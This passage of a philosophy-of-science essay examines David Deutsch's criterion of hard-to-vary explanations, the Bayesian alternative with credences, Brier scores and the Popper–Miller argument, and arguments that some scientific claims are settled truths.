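On this view a failed prediction creates a problem but does not by itself refute a theory. Scientists may solve the problem by changing the theory or by changing something else, or they may leave it unsolved for now. They have refuted the theory only when it is no longer a good explanation and they have a good rival that explains at least as much. In 2011 an experiment seemed to show neutrinos, which are very light subatomic particles, moving faster than light. Nobody produced a good explanation that changed the laws of physics, and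 the only good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable. Deutsch accepts Duhem and Quine's point that logic does not settle which assumption is at fault. He thinks this does little harm because, although there are always countless things one could blame, there is usually at most one good explanation.

Deutsch's account fits the history of Mercury better than the idea that a single anomaly refutes a theory. From 1859 to 1915 Newton's theory had a problem, and physicists reasonably kept using it because they had nothing better. Einstein's theory then turned the problem into a refutation. On this account, calling a theory "refuted" is a judgment about which theory to keep. A person may have excellent reason to think a theory false before anyone has a replacement, as Hall did when he altered Newton's law. Deutsch would say that "Newton's theory is false" doesn't explain anything.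 He would be right, but the statement may still be true and worth knowing.

Experiments can even refute a theory whose predictions all come true. Suppose theory D predicts that a measurement will always give 1, while theory E predicts only that it will give 1, 2 or 3. If the result is 2, D has a problem. If the result is 1 every time, none of E's predictions has failed, but D explains why 2 and 3 never occur and E does not. E is then the worse explanation, and the experiments have refuted it. Calling the run of 1s a coincidence is no defence of E, because anything can be called a coincidence. If nobody had thought of D, the first result of 1 would not have been a problem for E.

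Deutsch concludes that results which agree with a theory never support it, a view most scientists would reject. In his view, such a result is just one more thing for the theory to explain, and it can help the theory only indirectly, by creating a problem for a rival theory. For the same reason, he sees no point in asking how probable a theory is.

In his book, however, Deutsch says that explanations that have passed stringent tests become extremely good, because they have had to fit so much. In the example, the run of 1s leaves D as the only good explanation of the results. Most people would call that support for D. Deutsch can reject the word "support", since he denies that the results make D more likely to be true, but then he must explain why scientists should care that one explanation is better than another.

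One can hold that theories are mistaken and correctable without denying that evidence can support them. The philosopher John Norton, in *Inductive Fallibilism*, describes a science as passing through stages in which experience strongly supports the results, though some of them are false. Later stages correct the errors and are open to correction themselves. Science still moves from misconceptions to better misconceptions, but this view needs an answer to Hume's problem of induction, and Deutsch thinks nobody has one.

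### Better and truer

For Deutsch, the facts determine which of a theory's assertions are true, and nothing we learn changes that. How good a theory is as an explanation depends on what else people know at the time. A bad explanation can therefore be true, or at least truer than a good one.

Aristarchus of Samos, who argued in the third century BC that the Earth goes around the Sun, probably had a truer theory but a worse explanation than those who put the Earth at the centre. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over a year, but nobody could detect this shift until the 1830s. His theory also seemed to conflict with what people knew about motion until they understood why a moving Earth does not leave falling objects behind.

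For Deutsch, one theory is less true than another if it makes only some of the other's true assertions and all of the other's false ones, perhaps along with further false ones. This resembles Popper's definition of verisimilitude, which cannot rank one false theory as closer to the truth than another, and it may share that defect. Deutsch says only that the ordering is partial, since two theories may overlap only in part or be wrong in different places. "Better" is also a partial ordering, because one theory may explain more while another agrees better with the rest of what we know.

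So scientists can judge which explanations are better, but they cannot see which are truer. Deutsch writes that they correct the flaws they notice in their explanations in the hope that this will correct real flaws. He insists that no method can guarantee this or even make it probable. Yet in his book he asks how "ever truer and more detailed explanations" come to exist in our brains, which assumes that they do. *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review of the book in Physics Today, points to this gap when it calls the way misconceptions improve "far from settled". Deutsch works out in detail what makes one explanation better than another, but he gives much less reason to think that better explanations are on the whole truer.

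### What Newton and Einstein share

If explanations describe what exists, Newton's explanation of gravity looks like a failure, because it describes a force that does not exist. Brett Hall, one of Deutsch's two interviewers in 2023, asked in what sense such explanations get us closer to reality, and Deutsch gave two answers.

Newton's theory and Einstein's share much of their content. Both put the Sun at the center of the solar system and explain the planets' orbits by the Sun's mass, though in Newton's theory that mass pulls on the planets and in Einstein's it curves spacetime.

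Finding this common ground requires describing Newton's explanation less exactly than Newton did and leaving out the force. Described that loosely, the myths about winter also have something in common, which is that the gods did it. But the common part of Newton's and Einstein's theories still rules a good deal out. If the Sun's mass governs the planets, then a heavier Sun would make a planet at the same distance go around faster, and without any Sun the planets would leave. "The gods did it" has no such consequences. Deutsch's answer therefore shows that Newton was right about more than his numbers. However, because both theories share this content equally, it cannot show which of them is the improvement.

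Deutsch's other answer does have a direction, because Newton's theory contains problems that Einstein's theory solves. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, and people had asked what that could mean long before Einstein. It was also unclear why a universe that had lasted forever had not collapsed under its own gravity. And if the universe is infinite, or very big, there should be a star in every direction and the night sky should be white, a problem known as Olbers' paradox.

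Deutsch finds the same relation between Kepler and Newton. Galileo would not accept that planets move in ellipses, because Kepler could not explain why they should. Circles at least had a justification in the philosophy of the time, which held that the circle was the perfect shape. Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance explains how an orbit can be either a circle or an ellipse.

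The speed of gravity is Deutsch's strongest example, since in general relativity changes in gravity travel at the speed of light. His examples about the universe as a whole are less clear-cut. In 1917 Einstein added a term to his equations to stop the universe from collapsing or expanding. The night sky is dark mainly because the universe has a finite age, so light from most of it has not reached us. General relativity allows universes with and without a beginning, and astronomers had to find out by observation which kind we live in.

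Solving a predecessor's problems is a sign of a better explanation, but by Deutsch's own distinction it is not a sign of a truer one. This is Popper's step from one problem to the next, with explanation added. It does show that Newton's work was not wasted, because without his theory nobody would have had these problems to solve.

### Objections to "hard to vary"

Much of Deutsch's view depends on being able to tell which explanations are hard to vary, but he gives no exact test. Newton's theory is a difficult case. It contains a constant, G, which sets how strongly masses attract each other. Astronomers could work out the product of G and the Earth's mass, but not the two separately, until Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between weights in his laboratory in 1798. Before then, a larger G with a lighter Earth would have fitted the planets' orbits equally well. Many variants of the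 theory accounted for the facts, which is how Deutsch describes a bad explanation, yet it was the best theory anyone had.

Deutsch says that Cavendish performed a measurement, not an experiment in the strict sense, because only one explanation was involved. That seems right, and it suggests that variants which differ only in a number do not count as different explanations. But Hall's law of gravity also differed from Newton's only in a number. Someone has to judge which details matter, and they cannot do so from the phrase "hard to vary" alone.

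Deutsch grants in the 2016 paper that people may disagree in good faith about what counts as a problem, or even as an explanation. He thinks this is harmless because his rules are not supposed to certify anything. Two physicists who disagree will pursue different research, and one of them may find something that both regard as a flaw. This is a good answer for deciding what to work on next, but it is less satisfying if scientific knowledge is supposed to be a ranking of theories, because then people who disagree about the ranking also disagree about what we know.

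Some readers think Deutsch has only renamed simplicity. *The Worldview of David Deutsch*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that an explanation is hard to vary when it has no redundant parts, which makes the criterion a form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. The post also calls the criterion rather subjective compared with a measure such as the length of the computer program needed to state a theory.

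Deutsch had already rejected Occam's razor because "Demeter did it" is very simple but also very easy to vary. The explanation doesn't work without someone in Demeter's role, so she isn't redundant, but any other god would do. We can find this fault by asking what could replace her, but not by looking for redundant parts.

His more ambitious reply, in the 2023 interview, is that simplicity cannot come before physics. The length of a program depends on what computers can do, which depends on the laws of nature. So if we choose the laws that are simplest by this measure, we have assumed some physics in making the choice. He says quantum computers have already made some things simple that used to be complex.

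This last example is weaker than it sounds. A quantum computer can do some calculations far faster than an ordinary one, but an ordinary computer can simulate it, given enough time. The length of the shortest program for a task can therefore differ between them by no more than a fixed amount, the length of the simulating program. A defender of the measure would add that Turing defined his computer mathematically, without any physics. Deutsch can still ask why theories that are short in that language should be more likely to be true. But the LessWrong post raises the same question about his own criterion, since neither simplicity nor being hard to vary comes with an explanation of why it should lead to the truth.

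Other critics say that Deutsch is unfair to his opponents. He claims that most philosophy courses teach that a belief is knowledge only if some authority designates it as true or probable. A commenter on another *Book Review* on LessWrong replies that nobody thinks of justification in this way. Most people take justification to mean evidence, which can be reliable without being certain. Deutsch would answer that the senses are one more false authority. But a thermometer reading differs from a pope's word because anyone can check it against another thermometer.

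Like Popper, Deutsch also rejects instrumentalism. Physics Today calls this dismissal premature if our best theories are false, and Deutsch himself accepts that false models can be useful. He holds that nothing in nature is truly random, but in the 2016 paper he accepts models that treat dice as random, as long as we have a good explanation of why the difference does not matter. The same applies to an engineer who uses Newton's force of gravity.

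Deutsch comes closest to explaining why hard-to-vary explanations should be true at the end of his discussion of the seasons. He says that falsehoods are easy to invent and therefore easy to vary once found, while good explanations are hard to find and hard to vary. The first half is convincing. If a hundred versions of a myth fit the facts equally well, and at most one of them can be true, there is no reason to believe the one we happened to hear. But this sounds very much like an argument about probabilities, which Deutsch wants to avoid. It also counts only against explanations that are easy to vary. Newton's theory, for example, was false even though it was harder to vary than any rival for two hundred years.

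## The Bayesian alternative: degrees of belief in theories

Deutsch sees no point in asking how probable a theory is, but the question is central for Bayesians, who include many statisticians and philosophers of science. They hold that a rational person has a credence in each theory, which is a degree of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and that evidence should raise or lower it. On this view, people become less wrong as their credences in true statements rise and their credences in false ones fall. This could happen even if all false theories were equally far from the truth, so Bayesians seem to keep what is attractive in the less-wrong view without having to rank false theories by how close they are to the truth.

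### How evidence changes a credence

Bayesians require credences to obey the rules of probability and to change according to a theorem of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, call his approach the most widely known answer to Hume's problem of induction. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the theorem is:

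p(h given e) = p(e given h) × p(h) ÷ p(e)

Here p(h) is the credence in h before the evidence, p(e given h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true, and p(e) is the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose an astronomer in 1860 has a credence of 0.5 that Vulcan exists. She runs a search that would find the planet four times out of five if it existed, and she sees nothing. The probability of a failed search was 0.2 if Vulcan exists and 1 if it does not, so the overall probability was 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Her credence in Vulcan should now be 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17. If a second, independent search of the same quality also fails, her credence should fall to about 0.04.

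Refutation is the extreme case of Bayesian updating. If h rules out e, then p(e given h) is 0, and observing e reduces the credence in h to 0. If h implies e, observing e multiplies the credence in h by 1 ÷ p(e), which is large when e was unexpected. This agrees with Popper's view that severe tests count for most and that repeating them counts for less and less. Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, therefore regards Bayesianism as an extension of Popper's method. It lets a Bayesian say how strongly people should believe a theory, which Popper would not say even of the best-tested one.

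Bayesians can also use the theorem to apportion blame when a prediction fails, a problem that Popper left largely to the scientist's instinct. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applied it to the Moon, which seemed to be speeding up very slowly in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers celebrated a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing, such as friction from the tides, alters the Earth's rotation enough to matter. (If the Earth turns more slowly, the days grow longer and the Moon seems to move faster.)

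Dorling argued that this was rational. He guessed that a typical astronomer had a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary hypothesis. He judged that only about 2 percent of the astronomer's credence in rivals to Newton went to theories that would produce such an effect by themselves. Leaving out a factor that cancels, the observed speeding-up had a probability of 0.4 if Newton's theory was true and 0.412 if it was false. Because these are nearly equal, the credence in Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the credence in the auxiliary hypothesis falls from 0.6 to 0.003. Even an astronomer who began with 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary hypothesis would end with 0.56 and 0.07.

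Newton's theory was safe because almost none of its rivals could explain the result either. It lost that protection for Mercury's perihelion in 1915, when Einstein's theory implied the missing 43 arcseconds. The Bayesian calculation thus leads to Deutsch's conclusion that a refutation needs a good rival. Its weak point is the figures. Dorling checked that moderate changes in them make little difference, but the outcome depends mostly on the 2 percent, and someone who chose that figure freely could excuse a good deal of dogmatism.

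The same arithmetic applies to Deutsch's theories D, which allows only the result 1, and E, which allows 1, 2 or 3. If E makes each result equally likely, five 1s in a row have a probability of 1 under D and 1/243 under E, so the odds on D grow 243-fold. But Deutsch meant E to be a theory in which every result happens, each in a different universe, and the Bayesian has no such probabilities for that theory. Bradley thinks that Deutsch has no answer either. E implies that the result 1 will happen, so Bradley asks why E fails to explain it. As Bradley reads him, Deutsch gives a circular reply, that E gives us no reason to expect a 1 because a 1 would be a problem for E, and that a 1 would be a problem because E does not account for it.

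### Accuracy as a measure of being less wrong

Bayesians often measure how wrong a credence is with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that value and the credence. If the statement is true, a credence of 0.8 has a penalty of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a credence of 0.6 has one of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it is false, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.36, so the higher credence gets a smaller penalty only when the statement is true.

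Nobody can lower their expected penalty by misreporting what they believe. Someone whose credence is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if she reports 0.8, and 0.2 if she reports either 0.6 or 1. The score also gives a reason to obey the rules of probability. A person with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a total penalty of 0.52 whatever the weather, while credences of 0.5 in each would give 0.5. Mărginean (2026) notes in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* that for any credences that break the rules, others that obey them have a lower penalty whichever statements are true.

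Bayesians can also explain why evidence should make people less wrong. Before her first search for Vulcan, the astronomer's penalty is 0.25 whether or not the planet exists. She has a 0.4 chance of seeing it, which would reduce the penalty to 0. She has a 0.6 chance of seeing nothing, which would lower her degree of belief to 0.17 and her expected penalty to about 0.14. On average, she therefore expects the search to reduce her penalty from 0.25 to about 0.08.

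Popper could not offer such a definite reason to expect progress. But the astronomer calculates her expected progress from her own credences, so if she has badly overrated her telescope, a failed search may take her further from the truth. The calculation also covers only hypotheses she has already thought of, and in 1860 nobody had thought of general relativity.

### Theories that imply the same evidence

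Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, argued that Bayes's theorem is no use for choosing between theories that fit the evidence equally well. If two incompatible theories both imply the evidence e, learning e multiplies the credence in each by the same factor, 1 ÷ p(e). For example, if the credences start at 0.3 and 0.1 and p(e) is 0.5, they rise to 0.6 and 0.2, so the first theory is still three times as probable as the second.

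Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, illustrates this with two theories: that all swans are white, and that all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white. However many white swans people see in Austria, the evidence never favors the sensible theory over the absurd one. Popper called this result "shattering", and Masrani concludes that probabilistic induction is impossible.

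That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem does separate theories that disagree about the evidence. A single white swan in Denmark refutes the violet theory, and a Bayesian has as much reason as Popper to go and look. Popper's historical example also counts against him. He compared Newton's theory with Einstein's on the evidence of 1917 and included the motion of Mercury's perihelion among the facts that both could explain. Newton's theory does not imply the extra 43 arcseconds per century in that motion, so for a Bayesian this evidence favored Einstein's theory.

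Popper is right, though, that nobody who stays in Austria can prefer the white theory unless she gave it more credence at the start, and the theorem gives no reason to do that. A Bayesian can find a reason elsewhere, because the violet theory has countless variants, with other colors and other countries, and they must share whatever credence she gives to theories of that kind. This restates Deutsch's complaint about easily varied myths in terms of probabilities. But it still assumes that the white theory deserves more credence than any one variant, and Hume would ask for a reason to assume that.

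Popper went further and argued that no theory can reach a probability of one half, because someone can always construct rivals that agree with it on everything observed so far and differ from it elsewhere. But his conclusion follows only if the rivals start with roughly equal credences. A person can give infinitely many rivals credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than 1.

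### The Popper–Miller result

Two years after writing those remarks, Popper published a more general argument in *Nature* with the philosopher David Miller. *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (Popper and Miller, 1983) divides any hypothesis h into two parts, "h or e" and "h or not-e", which together are equivalent to h. If both are true, then h is true whether or not e is.

Suppose that e turns out to be true. "h or e" is then certain, so its probability rises to 1. The probability of "h or not-e" becomes p(h given e), since "not-e" is no longer possible. Before the evidence it was p(not-e) + p(h and e), which equals 1 − p(e) + p(h given e) × p(e). Subtracting the old value from the new one gives the change:

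−(1 − p(h given e)) × (1 − p(e))

Neither bracket can be negative, so the change is never positive. The changes in the two parts add up to the change in h.

For example, a bag contains an ordinary coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws one at random, tosses it and gets heads. Let h be "it is the two-headed coin" and e be "the toss landed heads". The probability of h rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability of "h or e" rises from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4, and that of "h or not-e" falls from 3/4 to 2/3, a loss of 1/12. The gain minus the loss is 1/6, which equals the rise in the probability of h.

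Popper and Miller took "h or not-e" to be the part of a theory h that goes beyond the evidence e. On that reading, evidence always counts against the part of a theory that it does not prove, and a theory becomes more probable only because the evidence proves some of it. They called this result "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation" of probability. Deutsch repeats the argument in an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, and adds that he and a colleague have spent several years trying to write a clearer version.

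Critics accept the algebra but not Popper and Miller's interpretation of it. The probability of "h or not-e" falls simply because heads rules out one way the statement could have been true, which is that the coin landed tails. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains the main objection, which is that much of what h implies follows only from the two parts together. For example, h implies that the next toss will land heads. That prediction goes beyond the evidence, yet heads on the first toss raises its probability from 3/4 to 5/6.

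Popper and Miller could divide this prediction in the same way and again find a part whose probability falls. But a gambler who sees the first toss should still bet more on the second, and this is what most Bayesians mean by inductive support. Popper and Miller accepted the facts behind such objections and challenged their critics to find a better way to separate out what goes beyond the evidence.

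Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, also denies that the support for "h or e" is purely deductive. He describes two cases in which hypothesis and evidence have the same logical relations. In both, the evidence lowers the probability of "h or not-e" by 0.2. But it raises the probability of "h or e" by 0.3 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second, so overall it supports h in the first and counts against h in the second. The difference comes from how probable "h or e" was beforehand, not from logic. A blog post, *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022), makes the result look less surprising still. If the support for h is the sum of the support for two parts, and one part gains more than h does, it follows by subtraction that the other loses support.

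### Deutsch's three arguments

Deutsch accepts Bayes's theorem but objects to the idea that the aim of science is to increase credence in true theories. He gives three short arguments against this idea in *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science*.

Deutsch asks us to suppose that science tries to maximize some quantity, and that the theory "the Sun is powered by nuclear fusion" has an amount q of it. If the quantity were a probability, "the Sun is not powered by nuclear fusion" would have 1 − q. But this denial explains nothing, so it should have none. The argument shows that probability does not measure a theory's value. A Bayesian can agree, since she uses probability to say how strongly to believe a statement, not how much it is worth. She can add that some denials are worth knowing, such as that there is no planet Vulcan. She then needs another account of which truths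 to look for, and she can also use Deutsch's answer, explanatory power.

The argument from physics is harder to answer. Quantum theory and general relativity are incompatible, so the probability that both are true is 0, the same as the probability that the Earth is both flat and a cube. Yet together they contain much of what physicists understand about the world.

The usual reply is that no physicist has to believe both theories exactly. She can believe that quantum theory gives nearly correct results for atoms and general relativity for planets. These statements are compatible, and each can have a probability close to 1. Deutsch would probably answer that they leave out the explanation, as the spectators' rule about the conjurer's assistant does. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime, but the statement about its results could be true even if spacetime were not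 curved.

A Bayesian could hedge the explanation too, and give a high credence to "something much like curved spacetime guides the planets". This is better than a statement about results, and it may well be true. But "much like" makes sense only if one account of the world can be closer to the truth than another, so the Bayesian still needs the ranking claim she seemed able to do without.

Deutsch's last argument starts from the expectation that better theories will eventually replace all our best theories of fundamental physics. Anyone who expects this believes that our current best theories are false. Even if that belief is true, those theories still contain our deepest knowledge of physics.

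This is most damaging to the idea that being less wrong is only a matter of having accurate credences. Both Newton's theory and the flat-Earth theory are false, so someone who gives each a credence of 0 has a perfect Brier score on both. The scores don't reflect how much better Newton's theory is.

### Models that scientists know to be false

Statisticians face the same difficulty in everyday work. Martin and colleagues give the example of a medical trial, where the hypothesis that treated and untreated patients do exactly equally well on average often has a probability of zero whatever the data show. The hypothesis that they differ somehow is almost certain, but too vague to be very informative. Researchers also use simplified models that they know from the start are false. If they give such a model a probability of zero, Bayes's theorem can never raise it, because it only multiplies that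 zero by another number.

Suppose someone compares three models of the Earth, in which it is flat, a cube or a perfect sphere. The standard Bayesian calculation treats these as the only possibilities, and after a few measurements it gives the sphere a probability of perhaps 0.99. The Earth is not a perfect sphere, so 0.99 cannot be the probability that the model is true.

The philosopher Olav Vassend proposes reading the figure as the probability that the sphere is the closest to the truth among the models considered. His *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2022) also sets out a second reading, on which 0.99 is the probability the sphere would have if one of the three models were true. In *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (2016), Vassend finds it hard to fit approximate truth into Bayesianism, but thinks the comparison "closer to the truth than the others" can fit.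 The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto, in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), agrees with Vassend's basic idea but thinks the technical details need correcting.

The proposal gives the calculations a sensible meaning, but the closest of three models may still be a bad one. It is also less clear how to apply Bayes's theorem. If the Earth is a perfect sphere, the probability that its diameters differ by 44 kilometers is 0. If the sphere is only the closest of the three models, the probability of that difference depends on how far the closest model is likely to be from the truth, which the model doesn't specify. Most importantly, the proposal assumes that false models can be ranked by how close they are to the truth.

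Popper came close to this position. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* he denies that a well-tested theory is probably true, because one counterexample anywhere in the universe would make it false. But he says "it is highly probable that it is truth-like", since otherwise its successes would be an extraordinary accident. His own argument about the swans counts against this. The violet theory has exactly the same record in Austria as the white one, so success there cannot by itself make it probable that the white theory is closer to the truth.

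### Combining credence and closeness

Mărginean tries to build closeness to the truth into the Brier score. He shows why the ordinary score is not enough with two people who guess the age of Bob, who is 30:

| Age | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credences of the first person | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Credences of the second person | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If we add up the squared errors for all five ages, both people get 0.46, even though the first put more of her credence near the right age.

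Mărginean proposes weighting the errors differently once the truth is known. If errors on ages two years from the true one count double, the first person gets 0.48 and the second 0.54, as they should. He does not think one formula for the weights will suit every case. If there are 90 legs in a house where everyone has two, a guess of 94 may be better than 91.

The philosopher Graham Oddie argued in 2019 that no such combination can work, because any score with the Brier score's good properties must violate a plausible principle about closeness: someone who narrows a set of possibilities down to those nearest the truth never becomes less accurate. Mărginean points out that Oddie's proof uses a score that also covers every either-or combination of possibilities. He avoids the result by scoring only the basic possibilities, which exclude one another.

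The weights can also give people a reason to misreport their beliefs, which the ordinary Brier score never does. Suppose someone is sure that Bob is either 29 or 31 and thinks the two equally likely. If errors two years off count double, reporting her actual credences gives her a penalty of 0.75 whichever age is right. Reporting 3/7 for 29, 1/7 for 30 and 3/7 for 31 would lower the penalty to about 0.71. She does better by claiming some belief in 30, which she is certain is wrong, because it is close to both of the ages she thinks possible. Mărginean means the weights for judging guesses once the truth is known, so this need not spoil the verdict on past guesses.

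## The objection that much of science is simply true

Popper, Deutsch and the Bayesians take most of their examples from fundamental physics, where even the best theories are probably false. But scientists also say that red blood cells carry oxygen, and nobody expects a later theory to replace that statement with a less wrong one. Some philosophers argue that science has found many truths like this and progresses by finding more.

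### Progress as the growth of knowledge

In *What is Scientific Progress?*, the philosopher Alexander Bird (2007) argues that scientific progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Bird takes knowledge to require both truth and justification, so a lucky guess does not count. Suppose that in 1700, when astronomers knew of six planets, an astrologer had concluded from a horoscope that there were eight and had convinced every astronomer in Europe. Their beliefs would have come closer to the truth, but few people would say that astronomy had advanced.

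Philosophers who measure progress by closeness to the truth reply that a science can come closer to the truth before anyone has reason to think it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) distinguishes real progress from estimated progress, which is what the evidence suggests. On this view, the horoscope would have produced real progress that nobody had grounds to claim. This is consistent, and the two sides may just mean different things by "progress". The more important difference is that Bird's account needs truths, because nobody can know a scientific theory that is false.

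### A test for settled claims

Peter Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, the first chapter of his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, argues that many scientific claims will last as long as science does. KLG (2024), a biochemist who reviewed the book under those initials, quotes its opening list of eight. It includes these five:

- The Sun is a star.
- The Earth is a slightly tilted, spinning, oblate spheroid.
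- The Moon causes the tides.
- DNA has a double helix structure.
- Red blood cells carry oxygen around the body.

Vickers does not think that anyone, even a scientist, can confirm such claims by going through all the evidence, because there is too much of it. He proposes to look at the scientists instead. A claim is settled if it meets two conditions:

1. At least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would state it without hedging and would call it an established fact.
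2. Those scientists form a large, international community with a diversity of perspectives.

A claim may be true without meeting these conditions, but Vickers says that no claim that met them has ever been overturned. In several cases scientists later built instruments that let them check. Vickers recounts in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* that scientists agreed that the continents drift before they observed the drift. Microscopes have also shown the hexagonal ring of the benzene molecule and the double helix of DNA.

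The obvious counterexample is nineteenth-century physicists' agreement on Newton's laws. In his book Vickers replies that about 99 percent of them were men, so the community was not diverse. But it is hard to think of a reason why a more mixed community would have doubted Newton. If sufficiently diverse communities are a recent development, the test also has a short record. KLG quotes Vickers's claim that scientists have been infallible about such matters for at least a hundred years, but Newton's theory of gravity lasted for more than two hundred.

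Vickers infers from this record that settled claims will stay settled, an induction of the kind Popper and Deutsch reject. Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, tries to use risky predictions to explain why wide agreement should be a sign of truth. Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position to within one degree on either side, which a false hypothesis would do by luck about once in 180 tries. Alai concludes that the hypotheses the prediction needed had a 179/180 probability of being true.

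This confuses the probability that a false hypothesis will succeed with the probability that a successful hypothesis is false. Suppose only one in a thousand hypotheses is true. The true one will succeed, but so will five or six of the 999 false ones, so a successful hypothesis will have only about a 15 percent chance of being true. Alai rightly answers that scientists do not pick hypotheses at random, but then most of the confidence comes from trust in their judgment. He also admits that a prediction may need only part of a hypothesis, and that scientists may not be able to tell which part until later. Newton's exact law of gravity is false, so whatever was true in the theory that predicted Neptune was something less than the exact law.

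In *When is a Fact a Fact?*, a conversation between Jana Bacevic and Vickers, Vickers objects to Popper that if every theory were just waiting to be refuted, scientists should still be trying to refute the existence of dinosaurs. Popper did not ask for this, because he let critics treat most of what they believe as background knowledge while they question something else. The disagreement is about whether scientists have found out that dinosaurs existed or have merely stopped questioning it for now. Vickers claims that their existence is far beyond reasonable doubt, though not mathematically certain, and a fallibilist can accept that.

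### Bridges and speculations

Another objection to Popper is that he puts the laws engineers rely on in the same class as guesses. Maxwell, in *Improve Popper and Procure a Perfect Simulacrum of Verification*, lists results that nobody seriously doubts, such as the chemical properties of substances, the anatomy of the human body and the basic properties of the Moon and planets. He finds it absurd to call these as conjectural as a cosmologist's wildest speculation. People trust their lives to established results rather than to speculation whenever they cross a bridge, board an airplane or take a medicine.

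Popper can say that the engineer's laws have passed severe tests and the speculation has not. But he also insists that passing tests does not make a law more certain, so he can't use the tests to explain why the bridge deserves more trust. Maxwell (2006) argues in *Practical Certainty and Cosmological Conjectures* that, on Popper's account, the distinction between the laws and the speculation is only psychological. Maxwell considers the reply, on Popper's behalf, that a report about one piece of copper wire is more secure than a law about all copper because it covers only one place and time, and so can go wrong in far fewer ways. But Popper made little use of this point, and it would not help much with the bridge, because a driver needs to know how the steel will behave tomorrow.

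Maxwell thinks Popper has a worse problem, unrelated to certainty. The theory that gravity obeys Newton's law until the end of 2050 and then weakens with the cube of the distance fits every observation so far as well as Newton's law does. Someone could add well-tested laws about matters that Newton's theory does not cover, and replace the modified theory's wrong predictions, such as the one for Mercury, with the observed values. The resulting patchwork would have more content than Newton's theory and would have passed more tests, so by Popper's rules of 1934 scientists should prefer it.

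Popper later called such theories silly and left it to scientists to ignore them. Deutsch has a better answer. He objects that the patchwork is easy to vary, since any other year would do as well as 2050. Maxwell himself answers that physicists accept only unified theories, and so assume that nature has some kind of unity. No observation could refute this assumption, so Popper would not count it as scientific knowledge, yet physicists hold it more firmly than any particular theory. Maxwell wants them to state it openly so that they can criticize and improve it.

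He agrees with Popper that all factual knowledge is conjecture, and he does not conclude that scientists verify their theories. He also thinks physics goes from one false theory to another. His objection is therefore weaker against the less-wrong view than against Popper. Someone who ranks theories can place the engineer's laws far above the speculation, but still needs a reason to rely on that ranking when crossing the bridge.

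### Six kinds of statement

Neither a bridge nor a consensus settles whether scientific statements are all false. The answer depends on what kind of statement one asks about.

| Kind of statement | Example | Can it be exactly true? | What later work improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal law | Newton's law of gravity | Yes in principle, but this one is not | The law itself |
| Measured value | Mercury's perihelion shifts by 575.31 arcseconds per century | Hardly ever, if it means that exact number | The precision of the number |
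| Existence claim | Neptune exists | Yes | What people know about the object |
| Structure | DNA is a double helix | Yes, as a description of a shape | The dimensions and details |
| Historical fact | A large asteroid struck the Earth at the end of the Cretaceous period | Yes | The date, the causes and the effects |
| Classification | The Sun is a star | Yes, once the terms have a meaning | The definitions |

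"Less wrong" fits exact laws best, because an equation that covers every mass at every distance can be wrong in many ways. But nobody has shown that all laws are false. The law that no signal travels faster than light may be exactly right. Other generalizations involve no numbers, such as Vickers's example that ordinary speech travels through the air as compression waves.

Measured values also fit the view well. Scientists can avoid stating a falsehood by adding a margin of error, but the correct value can still fall outside it, because the margin means only that the value probably lies inside. In 1919, for example, the British team in Brazil measured the deflection of starlight as 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds, but the correct value is 1.75.

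The view that theories only become less wrong does not fit claims that something exists, because Neptune either exists or does not. Le Verrier got the size of its orbit wrong, and later astronomers corrected him, but they did not have to correct his claim that the planet exists. Popper's own logic favors the critics here, since a single example proves that something exists, provided that scientists are entitled to accept the report of it.

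Atoms are a harder case. Dellsén and Norton's *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem* uses them as an example of progress through false theories. John Dalton thought that atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson proposed that negatively charged electrons float in a positively charged material, Ernest Rutherford moved the positive charge into a tiny nucleus, and Niels Bohr had the electrons orbit the nucleus at fixed energy levels. All four were wrong about what atoms are like. "Atoms exist" is false if "atom" means something indivisible, and true if it means the smallest unit of a chemical element. In the second sense, the statement was true the whole time, and each theory was less wrong than the one before about the same things.

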